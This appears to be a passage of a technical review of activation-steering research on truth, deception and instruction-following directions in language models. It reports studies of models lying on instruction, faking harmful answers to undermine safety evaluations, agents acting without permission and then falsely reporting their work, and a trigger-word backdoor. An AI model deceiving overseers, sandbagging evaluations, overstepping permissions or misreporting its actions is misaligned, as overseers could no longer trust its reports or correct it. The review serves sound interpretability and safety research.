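| One true sentence after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | The sentence and its truth | The instruction, or an intention to follow it |
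| Honest and false reports written from the same starting point | Everything before the report | The decision to deceive, or the content of the report |
| A plain question, and the same question in a game that calls for a false answer | The fact | The game, the longer prompt, or the lie |

### Truth, confidence and the expected answer

A direction built from ordinary questions could track a model's confidence as easily as truth, because the two are hard to tell apart on such questions. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared measures based on a model's activations with P(True), the probability the model assigns to an answer being true. On three ordinary question sets, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.93 to 0.95 in Qwen2-7B, about as well as the activation-based measures did. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, P(True)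 had an AUC of only 0.64, while a probe on the activations reached 0.94.

Truth is also easy to confuse with the answer a task calls for. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. After reinforcement learning, Gemma-2-9B lied to the rival every time. A truth probe fitted only on conversations with allies then scored an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, ranking almost every case backwards. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

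Some simple algebra explains the reversal. (It is a restatement, not Jayabahu's notation.) Let $t$ be the true bit and $a$ the answer the task calls for, each coded as $+1$ or $-1$, and suppose a probe's score is

$$w_t\,t + w_a\,a$$

With an ally, $a = t$, so the score is $(w_t + w_a)\,t$ and we can't tell from the data how much of it comes from truth. With a rival, $a = -t$, so the score is $(w_t - w_a)\,t$. If the probe gives more weight to the expected answer than to the truth, it ranks the rival cases backwards, even though the truth can still be decoded.

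The probe fitted on both kinds of conversation had about twice as many training examples. The prompt also states the bit outright, so that probe may just be detecting a retained copy of it. Jayabahu's probes also show what can be decoded, not what the model uses. But the same ambiguity applies to steering vectors, since a "truth" vector built only from honest answers may act on the answer the model is about to give. Its threshold would then measure how firmly the model favours that answer.

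Refitting the probe for each condition can also create differences that come from the probes rather than the model. Jayabahu ran Llama-3.1-8B with 14 system prompts. Probes refitted for each prompt scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on the rival cases, whereas a single fixed probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. A researcher who builds a new steering vector for each prompt could likewise find different thresholds because the vectors changed.

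Even with perfectly identified directions, truth and intention can have different thresholds. As an invented example, let the margin for the true answer over a false one be

$$M = k\,d$$

where $k$ is how strongly the model represents the true answer, and $d$ is $+1$ if it intends to be honest and $-1$ if it intends to deceive. With $k = 4$ and $d = -1$, the margin is $-4$ and the model lies. Raising $d$ by more than 1 makes it tell the truth, and so does lowering $k$ by more than 4, because the model then has the fact backwards and lies about that. The thresholds are 1 and 4, but setting either quantity to zero removes the whole margin.

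The example also shows how real effects can cancel out in an average. Raising $k$ by 2 moves the margin from 4 to 6 when the model is honest, but from $-4$ to $-6$ when it is deceptive. Steering towards truth therefore changes the margin on every prompt, but the average change over equal numbers of honest and deceptive prompts is zero.

### Steering towards correct answers

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early method meant to elicit truthful answers by adding vectors to the outputs of attention heads as the model writes. Marks and Tegmark (2024) gave evidence that models represent the truth of factual statements linearly. They found that a simple difference of means could match or beat trained probes at separating true statements from false ones.

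Cho and colleagues worked with the whole residual stream instead. They trained a probe on right and wrong answers to the same questions, then added its direction at layer 20 of Qwen2-7B while the model answered 617 new TruthfulQA questions. The error rate was 0.56 without steering, 0.61 at a strength of $-5$ and 0.52 at $+5$. That is a swing of 9.1 percentage points, whereas a random direction and a perpendicular one each moved the error rate by less than one point. Across six models the swing ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points. (The paper's abstract gives 9.1 points for all six, but that figure is for Qwen2-7B alone.)

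The direction therefore has specific but limited control over correctness. Steering towards correct answers removed about 4 of the 56 percentage points of error. The effect grew steadily over the strengths tested, so stronger steering might have removed more.

Cho and colleagues also erased the direction and concluded that it was necessary. But they then measured a probe's accuracy, not the accuracy of the model's answers. The probe's accuracy fell to chance in all five models tested. This should happen when a method removes the information a linear probe can detect, whether or not the model uses that information. To measure reliance, they would need to erase the direction while the model answers questions and count the errors.

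The direction also depended on the dataset. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other question sets, depending on the model. They scored below chance on a further set, HaluEval, although a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions were almost perpendicular (absolute cosine 0.08). If a truth vector fails on a new kind of question, the simplest explanation may be that it was derived from the wrong data.

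### Overriding an instruction to lie

In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues found that some models respond to harmful requests with answers that look harmful but are deliberately wrong. To detect such answers, they trained a probe on 306 pairs of examples. Each pair used the same true sentence, such as one placing the Eiffel Tower in Paris, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be dishonest. Because the sentence is true in both cases, the probe can't be detecting falsehood, but it may be detecting the instruction.

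They then steered QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, along the probe's direction. In one test, the questions were school mathematics problems rewritten around harmful topics, and a system prompt told the model to answer harmful questions with deliberate errors. An answer counted as dishonest if it was wrong and the model could solve the harmless version of the problem. Steering one way reduced dishonest answers to 5%, and steering the opposite way raised them to 96%.

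The reduction in dishonesty is better evidence than the rise to 96%. Steering that damaged the model would produce more wrong answers, which this test counts as dishonesty, but it is much less likely to make the model solve problems correctly. Damage might therefore explain part of the rise, and the main text does not report a random-direction control that could rule this out. Even the reduction is limited evidence, because the direction came from an instruction to be dishonest and was used here to cancel another such instruction. It doesn't show what the model relies on when it deceives without being asked.

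In another test, the model had to choose between faking a harmful answer, refusing and complying. Panfilov and colleagues report that steering decreased dishonesty by 22% and increased it by 27%. The main text does not specify whether these are percentage points. If the model had faked answers half the time without steering, a fall of 22 points would leave 28%, while a relative fall of 22% would leave 39%. Either way, steering changed the model's choice in both directions, but these figures can't be compared directly with the 9.1 points for correctness.

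Steering may also change the model's final answer indirectly, by changing the written reasoning that the model then follows. On the mathematics test, the probe and a GPT-5 monitor that read QwQ-32B's chain of thought detected deception equally well, each with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 96%. Panfilov and colleagues think the monitor did well because the model wrote down its intention to deceive.

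### Instructed and spontaneous deception

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared lies that a model is instructed to tell with lies that it tells without instruction. Llama-3.1-70B received scenarios containing a fact and a question about it. Some prompts instructed the model to be honest or deceptive, while others only gave it an incentive to deceive. Luikham built steering vectors from the last token of each kind of prompt and added them at layers 19 to 32. A judge model scored the responses from 0 to 100 for fabrication (stating something false) and omission (leaving out the relevant fact).

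| Prompts and behaviour | Score before subtracting | Instructed vector subtracted | Spontaneous vector subtracted | Score before adding | Instructed vector added | Spontaneous vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive, fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 |
| Incentive, omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
| Instruction, fabrication | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 | 0.0 | 78.3 | 22.4 |
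| Instruction, omission | 80.2 | 14.3 | 40.2 | 1.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 |

(For the prompts with instructions, the scores before subtracting come from prompts that asked for deception, and the scores before adding come from prompts that asked for honesty.)

Each vector worked to some extent on the other kind of prompt. Luikham concludes that the instructed vectors generally worked better. This is true of fabrication, but for omission under an incentive, the spontaneous vector did better in both directions.

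The fabrication score of 6.2 creates a floor effect, because no vector can lower it by more than 6.2 points. Luikham therefore looked only at scenarios in which the model had fabricated something before steering. Subtracting the instructed vector made 96.6% of these responses honest, and subtracting the spontaneous vector made 86.2% honest, which is consistent with 28 and 25 out of 29 responses. Random vectors made 35% honest, perhaps partly because some of the original fabrications were borderline and would have changed with any disturbance. The instructed and spontaneous vectors still made far more responses honest than random vectors did, so the low average score had hidden a real effect.

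It is hard to explain the vectors' success by saying that they reversed a representation the model had already formed. Vectors from the last prompt token steered better than vectors from the response, even though a probe could barely predict spontaneous deception at the last prompt token. The probe's balanced accuracy was 0.53 at that token (chance is 0.5) and 0.93 on the response tokens.

Over the response tokens at layer 35, the cosine between the instructed and spontaneous directions was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. At the last prompt token, it was only 0.05 and 0.01 (chance level is about 0.01). Luikham steered at earlier layers, so these aren't the cosines between the vectors added there. But they also suggest that two nearly unrelated directions can each make the model deceptive or honest. If so, the strength needed along one would be weak evidence of how much the model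 relies on the other.

### Lie detectors that give no control

*The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) studies agents that act without permission and then report on their work. In one episode, an agent deployed software with another person's key, asked for permission afterwards, was refused, and reported that the deployment could not go ahead. Confusion about what had happened doesn't fully explain such reports, because inserting a true log of the actions before the report only lowered the share of false reports after these late requests from 0.80 to 0.71. Steering along a probe for the fact that decided whether the action was allowed did not reduce false reports, whose share was 0.22 before and 0.23 after. The steering probably failed because it targeted the wrong variable, since these agents already had the fact.

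To find an honesty direction, they had one model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, write many reports from the same point in an episode. They subtracted the average activation for the false reports from the average for the honest ones, and averaged the differences over 87 episodes. A strength of 1 was the natural gap between honest and false reports along this direction. They applied the push at five layers, starting after the first 16 generated tokens. These are the results on the development episodes:

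| Strength, in natural gaps | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False reports without steering | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| False reports with steering | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Share of steered runs that gave a report | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

On 110 new episodes, steering with the honesty direction at a strength of 8 reduced the share of false reports from 71% to 44%. With a random direction, the share was 69%. In a direct comparison of the two, 67% of reports were false with the random direction and 45% with the honesty direction. In a replication on 196 further episodes, the share fell from 77% to 52% with the honesty direction.

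The steered text was often garbled, and 20% of the runs gave no report, compared with 4% under the random direction. Missing reports don't explain the improvement, because the rate of false reports still fell from 0.62 to 0.36 when missing reports were counted as not false in both conditions. A blind audit also found that the judge had missed more lies in the unsteered reports than in the steered ones. Correcting for this increased the estimated fall to 39 points.

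The strength required is the most useful result for judging reliance. Adding one natural gap, which moves a typical false report to the level of a typical honest one along this direction, had no effect. Clamping the component at the same strength had no effect either. The total push at strength 8 was probably even larger than it sounds, because the pushes at the five layers add up. So the honesty of these reports does not seem to depend much on ordinary variation along this direction. The vector may partly reflect what the reports say, which is a result of the decision to lie rather than its cause.

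The steering worked through the model's reasoning. Steering only the reasoning reduced the rate of false reports from 0.79 to 0.56, about as much as steering both the reasoning and the report. Steering only the report made the model repeat itself. Someone who steered only the report tokens would have found no usable effect and might have wrongly concluded that the direction had no control over false reports.

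The probes that best detected lies did not reduce false reports when used for steering. Fayyazi and colleagues used a probe to predict, before each report, whether it would be false, with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.88 on held-out development data. Steering against the probe's direction left the rate of false reports at 0.81, compared with 0.79 without steering. Doses of up to 64 standard deviations didn't help, and the largest raised the rate from 0.73 to 0.84.

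The way the detector was built helps to explain this. It used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the averages of the two groups and $\Sigma$ describes the variation within them. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ favours differences that are small but consistent. In the invented example about refusal, harmful and harmless prompts differed by 1 unit along one direction, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and by 4 units along another, with a standard deviation of 2. If the two vary independently, their weights are $1/0.1^2 = 100$ and $4/2^2 = 1$, so the detector points almost entirely along the first. (The researchers' version of the method softens this effect.)

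This null result is better explained by the detector having the wrong direction than by the model not relying on a representation of lying. The detector was almost perpendicular to the honesty direction, which did have an effect. It was also almost perpendicular to a second detector trained on the other half of the data (cosine $-0.02$), so neither can be the model's one stable representation of lying. The steering may also have been too weak, because 64 standard deviations may be a short distance along a direction in which activations hardly vary.

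The honesty direction failed when the researchers let episodes continue after an unauthorised action. In these episodes, agents rarely asked for permission late, and they lied in other ways. Steering with the same vector did not reduce false reports, which went from 0.29 to 0.34 per violation. The direction may again have been wrong, because the vector came from a different kind of lie. But when the researchers rebuilt the vector on the new episodes, they still found no dose that worked in a development sweep. The model may have no single direction for these lies, or the researchers may not have found it.

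### How broken text passed for lying

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tried to make an honest model lie by adding a deception direction to its activations, and to make a lying model tell the truth by subtracting it. To find the direction, Nyoma asked Qwen2.5-1.5B factual questions, either plainly or as part of a fiction game that called for a false answer, and took the average difference in activations between the two conditions.

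At first, adding the vector seemed to work in all eight test cases. Nyoma had counted a success whenever the correct word was missing from the answer. But the outputs showed that the model had not produced believable lies. In place of "Mercury" it wrote "Harmony", and in place of "Everest" it wrote "Snowfall". Nyoma then required a specific, plausible false answer, and the score fell from eight out of eight to zero at every layer and strength. The two rules treat the possible outputs very differently:

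| Output when the right answer is "Mercury" | Loose rule: the correct word is missing | Strict rule: a plausible false answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Mercury" | Failure | Failure |
| "I'm not sure" | Success | Failure |
| "Harmony" | Success | Failure |
| "Venus" (invented example) | Success | Success |

The loose rule would also have given a threshold, the smallest push that removes the correct word. That threshold would measure how easily the push disrupts the answer and would not be evidence about deception.

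Two things could explain why steering failed to induce lies. First, the vector comes from comparing a fiction game with a plain question, so it may mostly represent fiction, and Nyoma describes the steered text as fictional in style. Second, the text became incoherent at high strengths before any believable lie appeared, while moderate strengths made the model say it was unsure. A second vector, which Nyoma took from a bluffing game, worked no better, but it could also contain the game's framing.

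Subtracting the vector from a lying model did not make it answer truthfully in any of eight cases. This null result is harder to explain because the instruction to give a false answer was still in the prompt, so the model could have used it again at later layers and tokens. With only eight cases, a standard 95% interval also allows a true success rate of up to about 37%.

Nyoma concludes that deception is "linearly readable but not linearly writable", and contrasts the steering failures with an average AUC of 0.93 for detecting lies. But that AUC comes from a separate probe, not from the steering vector. The probe compared each activation with 48 reference prompts, so that a detector trained on one family of models could work on another. Its success also depended partly on prompt length. After Nyoma lengthened the honest prompts to match the others, the AUC for transfer from Qwen to Phi-3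 fell from 0.96 to almost zero, although the padding may have disturbed Phi-3 in other ways.

Another experiment by Nyoma counts against such a broad conclusion. Nyoma trained GPT-2 small to answer correctly unless a trigger word appeared, then steered the model towards honesty on prompts with the trigger. Correct answers rose from 7.7 to 10.0 out of 20, averaged over three training runs. The gain is modest, and Nyoma reports no random control for it. But the honest and deceptive prompts differed only in the trigger word, a cleaner contrast than a fiction game, and Nyoma had chosen the steering strength using separate training facts.

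### A checklist for null results

A null steering result has at least seven possible explanations. The table lists them in roughly the order it makes sense to check them, starting with those that can be checked using only the existing data.

| Explanation | How to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Floor or ceiling effect | See how common the behaviour is without steering. Retest the cases that show it, with random vectors for comparison. | Spontaneous fabrication in Llama-3.1-70B scored only 6.2 out of 100. |
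| Too few cases | Report an interval, not just the count or p-value. | Zero successes out of eight leaves a success rate of 37% possible. |
| Incoherence before the threshold | Score coherence separately, and count only coherent changes of answer. | Nyoma's model wrote "Harmony" before it wrote a believable lie. |
| Too small a dose | Raise the strength up to the coherence limit, and state it in natural units. | Fayyazi and colleagues saw no effect at 1 or 2 natural gaps, but a clear one at 8. |
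| Wrong layer or token | Test several layers, and steer the prompt, the reasoning and the answer separately. | Steering the agent's reasoning worked, but steering only its report did not. |
| Wrong direction | Build another vector from a cleaner contrast or from the new setting. | A good lie detector gave no control, while an almost perpendicular vector did. |
| No reliance | Remove or replace the representation, along with any backups, and measure the behaviour. | None of these nulls establishes it. |

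A null result can have more than one explanation. Fayyazi and colleagues also steered with an ordinary difference of means at several layers, and at most 37% of the runs produced a report. The model wrote about its violation in its reasoning but often never began its message to the user. The null result is mainly explained by the model becoming incoherent before the steering reached the threshold, but weaker steering or steering at different tokens might have worked.

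A positive control makes a null result much more informative. If a vector for another behaviour works at the same layer, tokens and strength, the steering method is probably sound. Even then, the null result shows only that the chosen vector doesn't control the behaviour under those conditions. The model could still rely on a representation of truth that the vector misses.

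## Instruction-following directions

A vector that makes a model follow instructions better may work in three ways. It may carry one particular constraint, such as writing in lowercase or answering in JSON. It may strengthen a general tendency to comply with the prompt. Or it may change which instruction the model follows when the system prompt and the user conflict. A steering threshold means something different in each case, and researchers often can't tell from the output alone which kind of vector they have.

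### Constraint, compliance and precedence

Suppose that the system prompt and the user disagree about whether the answer should be JSON or plain prose. As an invented example, let the margin for JSON over prose be

$$M = f + q\,g\,r$$

where $f$ is the pull towards JSON regardless of who asked for it, $g$ is the weight that instructions get in general, and $r$ is precedence, which is positive when the system outranks the user. The sign $q$ is $+1$ if the system wants JSON and the user wants prose, and $-1$ if they swap. With $f = -1$, $g = 4$ and $r = -0.5$, the margin is $-3$ in the first arrangement and $+1$ in the second, so the model obeys the user both times. To make it obey the system instead, a researcher has to go just past these changes:

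| What the vector changes | System wants JSON, user wants prose | System wants prose, user wants JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Pull towards JSON ($f$) | Raise by 3 | Lower by 1 |
| Weight on instructions ($g$) | No value of zero or more works | Lower by 2 |
| Precedence ($r$) | Raise by 0.75 | Raise by 0.25 |

A constraint vector pushes towards a particular format, so its sign has to change when the roles swap and the system prompt specifies the other format. Its threshold measures how strongly everything else favours the current format. Turning up a compliance vector only makes this model follow the user's instruction more firmly. Turning it down produces the system prompt's format in the second arrangement, but only because that format is prose, which the model already favours.

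The precedence vector works with the same sign before and after the roles are swapped, so swapping them is a simple way to identify such a vector. However, the preference for prose opposes its effect in one arrangement and adds to it in the other, so its threshold is three times as large in the first.

### Vectors for single constraints

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) built vectors of the first kind in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* by averaging the difference in activations between requests with an added instruction and the same requests without it. For format instructions, they added just enough of the vector at each token to bring the activation's projection onto it to the average for prompts that contained the instruction.

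With no instruction in the text, the four models met the format constraints about 10% of the time by accident and about 30% of the time with steering. With written instructions alone, they met them 60% to 90% of the time. Adding a natural amount of the direction at one layer therefore gave roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the gain from writing the instruction down. This is still evidence that the direction can control the models' output, not that the models rely on it.

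For length, they tried a range of strengths instead. One sample answer shrank from 15 sentences without steering to 3 at a strength of 20 and 1 at a strength of 40. When the length falls gradually like this, the threshold depends on what length the researcher counts as short.

Stolfo and colleagues built a vector from instructions not to use a word, but adding it made the model more likely to use the word, presumably because only the prompts with the instruction mentioned it. They got the intended effect by building a vector for including the word and subtracting it. Someone who kept increasing the strength of the original vector might have found no strength that worked and concluded that the model was unusually resistant to the instruction.

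Heo and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, looked for a more general direction, one that predicts whether a model will follow an instruction. The direction they found generalized to new tasks but not to new types of instruction, so it was narrower than a pure compliance direction would be.

Steering has remained much less effective than written instructions. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, tested five constraints on three models. The best steering method for each model averaged between 28% and 39%, compared with 90% to 96% for a written instruction. Steering worked better for the lowercase constraint than for some others, and no steering method ever got a model to end with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!".

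Stolfo and colleagues had also struggled with fixed endings, which they attributed to averaging over many different sentences. That can't explain the later failure, because the sentence was always the same. Constant steering may be a poor way to specify an exact sentence and when to write it. The models produced the ending when prompted to, so the lack of a threshold is weak evidence of how they represent the instruction.

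### When the system and the user disagree

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, studied precedence using 41 pairs of constraints that a response can't satisfy together. They ran each pair in both arrangements and checked the responses automatically. All eight models met at least 94% of the constraints when there was no conflict, but when there was one, they followed the system between 10% and 96% of the time.

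As a control, the researchers also put both instructions in the user's message, which removes the difference in role. Gemma-4-31B followed the system instruction 45 percentage points more often when the roles differed than in this control, and Llama-3.1-8B followed it 29 points less often. This comparison measures how much the outcome depends on the role without intervening on the activations.

In Llama, a probe at the last prompt token predicted which side would win with balanced accuracy of up to 0.97. A classifier given only the pair of constraints, the arrangement and the style of the prompts reached 0.80, because some constraints win far more often than others. Much of what the probe learned could therefore be about constraints rather than precedence.

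For steering, Balp-Straffon and colleagues used four of the conflicts in both arrangements, giving eight cells of 96 responses each, and compared four kinds of direction. They don't state the layer for the overall probe's figure, but the other results below are for layer 12. The rates count only responses that passed a filter for broken text, except in the overall probe's row.

| Direction | How they built it | Share of responses following the system |
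|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 0.132 |
| Four separate probes | Logistic regression on one conflict at a time | 0.11 to 0.26 at $\alpha = 5$ |
| Mean of the four probes | Equal-weight average, scaled to length one | 0.395 at $\alpha = 5$, 0.530 at $\alpha = 7$ |
| Overall probe | Logistic regression on the conflicts together | Weaker than the mean; 0.276 before filtering in one setting, where 98.3% of responses were repetition loops |
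| Mass-mean direction | Difference of means, adjusted for variation within each group | 0.156 at most |

The mass-mean direction separated the two outcomes best but was one of the least useful for steering. It uses the same formula as the lie detector that gave Fayyazi and colleagues no control over false reports. The comparison leaves out a random direction and the plain difference of means, which is the most common steering vector. The weak directions partly make up for the missing random direction, since they show that steering by a similar amount doesn't automatically favour the system.

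Balp-Straffon and colleagues also tried projection steering, which sets the component along the direction to a chosen target, as ablation to a reference value does, instead of adding a fixed amount. With matched targets, this reached 0.522, close to the 0.530 from adding a fixed amount. If prompts differed greatly in their natural projections, adding a fixed amount would push some much too far and others not far enough, while setting a target would avoid this. The similar results suggest that differences in natural projection matter little at this dose. Differences in threshold between these prompts would then come mainly from differences in their sensitivity and in the other support for each answer.

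Two of the eight cells never changed: JSON against plain text with the system asking for JSON, and one arrangement of past against present tense. The reverse arrangements of the same conflicts reached 0.85 and 0.95. Balp-Straffon and colleagues treat this as a limit on what the direction can do, but the role swap suggests that the vector behaves like a constraint vector for these two conflicts, favouring plain text in one and avoiding the past tense in the other. Steering produced plain text when the system asked for it, but not JSON when the system asked for that, though an illustration in the paper does show a steered answer in valid JSON, so there may have been a few exceptions. For the conflicts over list style and opening word, the vector raised compliance with the system in both arrangements, as a precedence vector should.

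The overall success rate of 0.530 covers only the responses that passed the filter, and it would be lower as a share of all responses. A plain average of the eight cells would be at least 0.59, so the filter apparently removed more responses from the cells that moved.

Some of the responses counted as successes were also poor answers. At $\alpha = 5$, one response avoided the past tense by switching to the future, telling a user who wanted to save money, "You will not be able to find any practical ways to save money". The checker counted any response without past-tense verbs as present tense, so it scored this one as following the system.

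### What a ranking by required strength would have concluded

If the threshold is the strength at which the model follows the system half the time, steering with the mean of the four probes reaches it between 6 and 7, and steering with the mass-mean direction never does. This difference mainly shows how well each method found a direction that changes the output, because the researchers built all these directions from the same kind of conflict in the same model. It doesn't show which direction Llama relies on most. A reader would pick the mass-mean direction by taking a high threshold as a sign of entrenchment, but the mean of the probes by taking a low threshold as a sign of dependence.

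Averaging could lower a threshold without any change in the model. Suppose each of $n$ probes has length one and a cosine of $\rho$ with a shared precedence direction, and the rest of each probe is specific to its own conflict and perpendicular to the others. The average then has a cosine with the shared direction of

$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\rho^2 + (1 - \rho^2)/n}}$$

With $\rho = 0.4$ and four probes, this is 0.66. If the model changes sides after moving 4 units along the shared direction, the threshold is 10 for a single probe and about 6 for the mean. (The derivation and figures are this reference's own.) This may partly explain why the mean worked better than any single probe, although the two stuck cells show that the mean was not a pure precedence direction.

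### Shorter answers whoever asked

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, tried to make Llama-3.1-8B obey the system prompt by using a steering vector derived from social cues. The model readily follows an instruction that the prompt attributes to a large majority of professionals. Zeng therefore took the average activation on conflicts with such a cue and subtracted the average on conflicts between system and user. The subtraction compares two kinds of prompt rather than obedience with disobedience, so the vector also contains any other differences between those prompts.

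The steering test used one question, about the capital of China. In one arrangement, the system instruction was to use fewer than 5 words and the user instruction was to use more than 30. In the other, these instructions were swapped. In both arrangements, the answer got shorter as the steering strength increased. In the first, a random vector of the same length also shortened the answer at high strengths. In the second, the random vector gave answers of about one word at every strength.

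Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction following regardless of which role gives the instruction. The vector clearly didn't act as a precedence vector, but a constraint vector for short answers would explain the results just as well. Shorter answers obeyed the system in one arrangement and the user in the other. Adding the same vector to prompts about something other than length, such as which language to use, could distinguish between these two explanations. Under either explanation, the steering strength at which the system's limit wins in the first arrangement doesn't measure how firmly the model puts users first.

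### An intention the model represents but often doesn't act on

People also leave some wishes unstated. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied messages in which someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse. The last part of each message was the same, but an earlier clause showed whether the sender wanted recognition or criticism. A probe on Qwen2.5-3B's activations identified the intention perfectly on phrasings it had not seen, while a classifier using only the words did no better than chance.

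When the sender wanted recognition, Qwen held back unrequested feedback 65% of the time. Steering at layer 30 raised this to 82% and then 98%. The text became less coherent beyond a coefficient of 1, so the useful range was narrow. A written instruction raised the rate to 93%, but a vague request to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45%.

Kwon describes the intention as represented but discarded when the model writes its reply, though "discarded" seems too strong. In the two Qwen models with this problem, feedback appeared in 35% to 40% of replies to people who wanted recognition and 77% to 80% of replies to people who wanted criticism. The clause about intention therefore changed the feedback rate by about 40 percentage points without steering, although some of that may come from the explicit request for criticism.

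It may be more accurate to say that the intention affects the decision but is sometimes outweighed by a habit of offering help. In an invented example, the margin for withholding feedback has $p = 2$, $s = 1$ and $o = -3$. The margin is $-1$, so the model gives feedback. The decision is close, so the threshold is small, and a push of just over 1 stops the feedback. Removing the intention lowers the margin to $-3$, but the reply doesn't visibly change. A researcher who only counted replies would conclude that the representation contributed nothing, even though it added 2 to the margin.

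The threshold also depends on where Kwon steers. The probe was already perfect at layer 24, but steering there left the rate at 67%, while steering at layer 28 raised it to 100%. Steering with a probe's direction worked at layer 30, after a difference of means had failed at layer 24. Fayyazi and colleagues found the opposite for honesty, but Kwon changed both the layer and the method, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered.

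Some random vectors had almost as large an effect as the intention vector. Kwon steered 24 messages towards each intention and counted how many more replies contained feedback in one direction than in the other. In Qwen2.5-3B, the difference was 14 for the intention vector, but one of 48 random vectors reached 13. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 16 and 15. For the contrast between wanting support and wanting help, random vectors did at least as well as the intention vector, even though a probe could identify that intention too.

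Steering towards recognition also reduced feedback to people who had asked for criticism. The rate fell from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model and from 80% to 12% in the other, but only from 68% to 42% in Llama-3.1-8B. The steering may have reversed the represented intention, or it may just have suppressed feedback. Kwon favours the first explanation because the steering vector was almost perpendicular to a direction for feedback. However, Luikham's results on deception suggest that nearly unrelated directions can control the same behaviour, so the angle doesn't rule out the second explanation.

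### A coefficient that works as a switch

Some methods strengthen an instruction by changing how much the model attends to it. Each earlier token has a vector called a key, and the model compares it with the current token's query to get an attention score. The softmax function then turns these scores into shares of attention. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (Kang and Kim, 2026) multiplies the keys of the instruction's tokens by $\alpha$.

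A simplified case shows why the size of $\alpha$ soon stops mattering. Suppose one instruction token has a score of $z$ and $N$ other tokens have scores of zero. The instruction's share of attention is

$$\frac{e^{\alpha z}}{e^{\alpha z} + N}$$

With $z = 1$ and $N = 100$, the share is 3% at $\alpha = 1$, 60% at 5 and 99.5% at 10. Increasing $\alpha$ to 1,000 can add only half a percentage point. The share reaches one half at $\alpha = \ln(N)/z$, which doubles from 4.6 to 9.2 if the other tokens increase from 100 to 10,000. A longer prompt would therefore raise the threshold even if the instruction mattered just as much. If $z$ is negative, increasing $\alpha$ takes attention away from the instruction. (This example is the reference's own.)

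Kang and Kim found the same saturation in Llama-3.1-8B. The total shift in the model's activations levelled off almost at once as $\alpha$ increased, and they compare $\alpha$ to an on/off switch. Accuracy stayed stable for values from 10 to 100,000. Their method probably contributes to that stability, because it accepts a steered token only if its probability in the unsteered model is at least half that of the most likely token. To vary the strength gradually, they change the number of layers they steer.

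If one instruction took effect at $\alpha = 20$ and another at 20,000, we would learn almost nothing about the model from the difference. Values below about 10 may be more informative, but they would still depend on prompt length. Scaling the instruction's keys raised accuracy from 77.5% to 81.8%, but scaling the keys of random prompt tokens also raised it, to 79.2%, so the gain isn't entirely specific to the instruction.

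### Removal tests

Few studies have removed an instruction direction. Balp-Straffon and colleagues, Zeng, and Kwon all base their main causal claims on adding vectors. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that projecting out a compliance direction left compliance at 20 out of 20. Because compliance was already at its maximum, the edit could have weakened the model's tendency to comply without changing any outcome.

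Replacement tests of single instructions are more informative. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), researchers told a model not to use a certain word, then replaced the activation at one position with the one from the same prompt without the instruction. When the model had obeyed, the replacement raised the banned word's probability by 0.38 at layer 27, so the model's obedience relied on that activation. When the model had disobeyed, the replacement lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15, so the instruction had apparently made the word more likely, much as Stolfo and colleagues' exclusion vectors did.

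Replacements before layer 18 had no effect, because later layers could still read the instruction from other positions. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) describes the opposite problem, an edit that comes too late. If a prompt asks which fruit is on a list and the answer is mango, replacing "fruit" with "metal" after the model has read the instruction doesn't change the answer. A null result at a late layer may therefore mean only that the model has already used the instruction.

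These replacement tests concern particular instructions, not compliance or precedence. To test precedence, researchers could take a prompt with conflicting instructions and set its projection along the precedence direction to the value it has when both instructions are in the user's message. Projection steering already makes this kind of edit and would need only a different target. In the example at the start, this sets $r$ to zero, which makes the margin $-1$ in both arrangements. The model then writes prose regardless of who asks for it. Its answer changes only where the user wanted JSON, so a researcher who tested only the arrangement where the user wanted prose would miss the effect.
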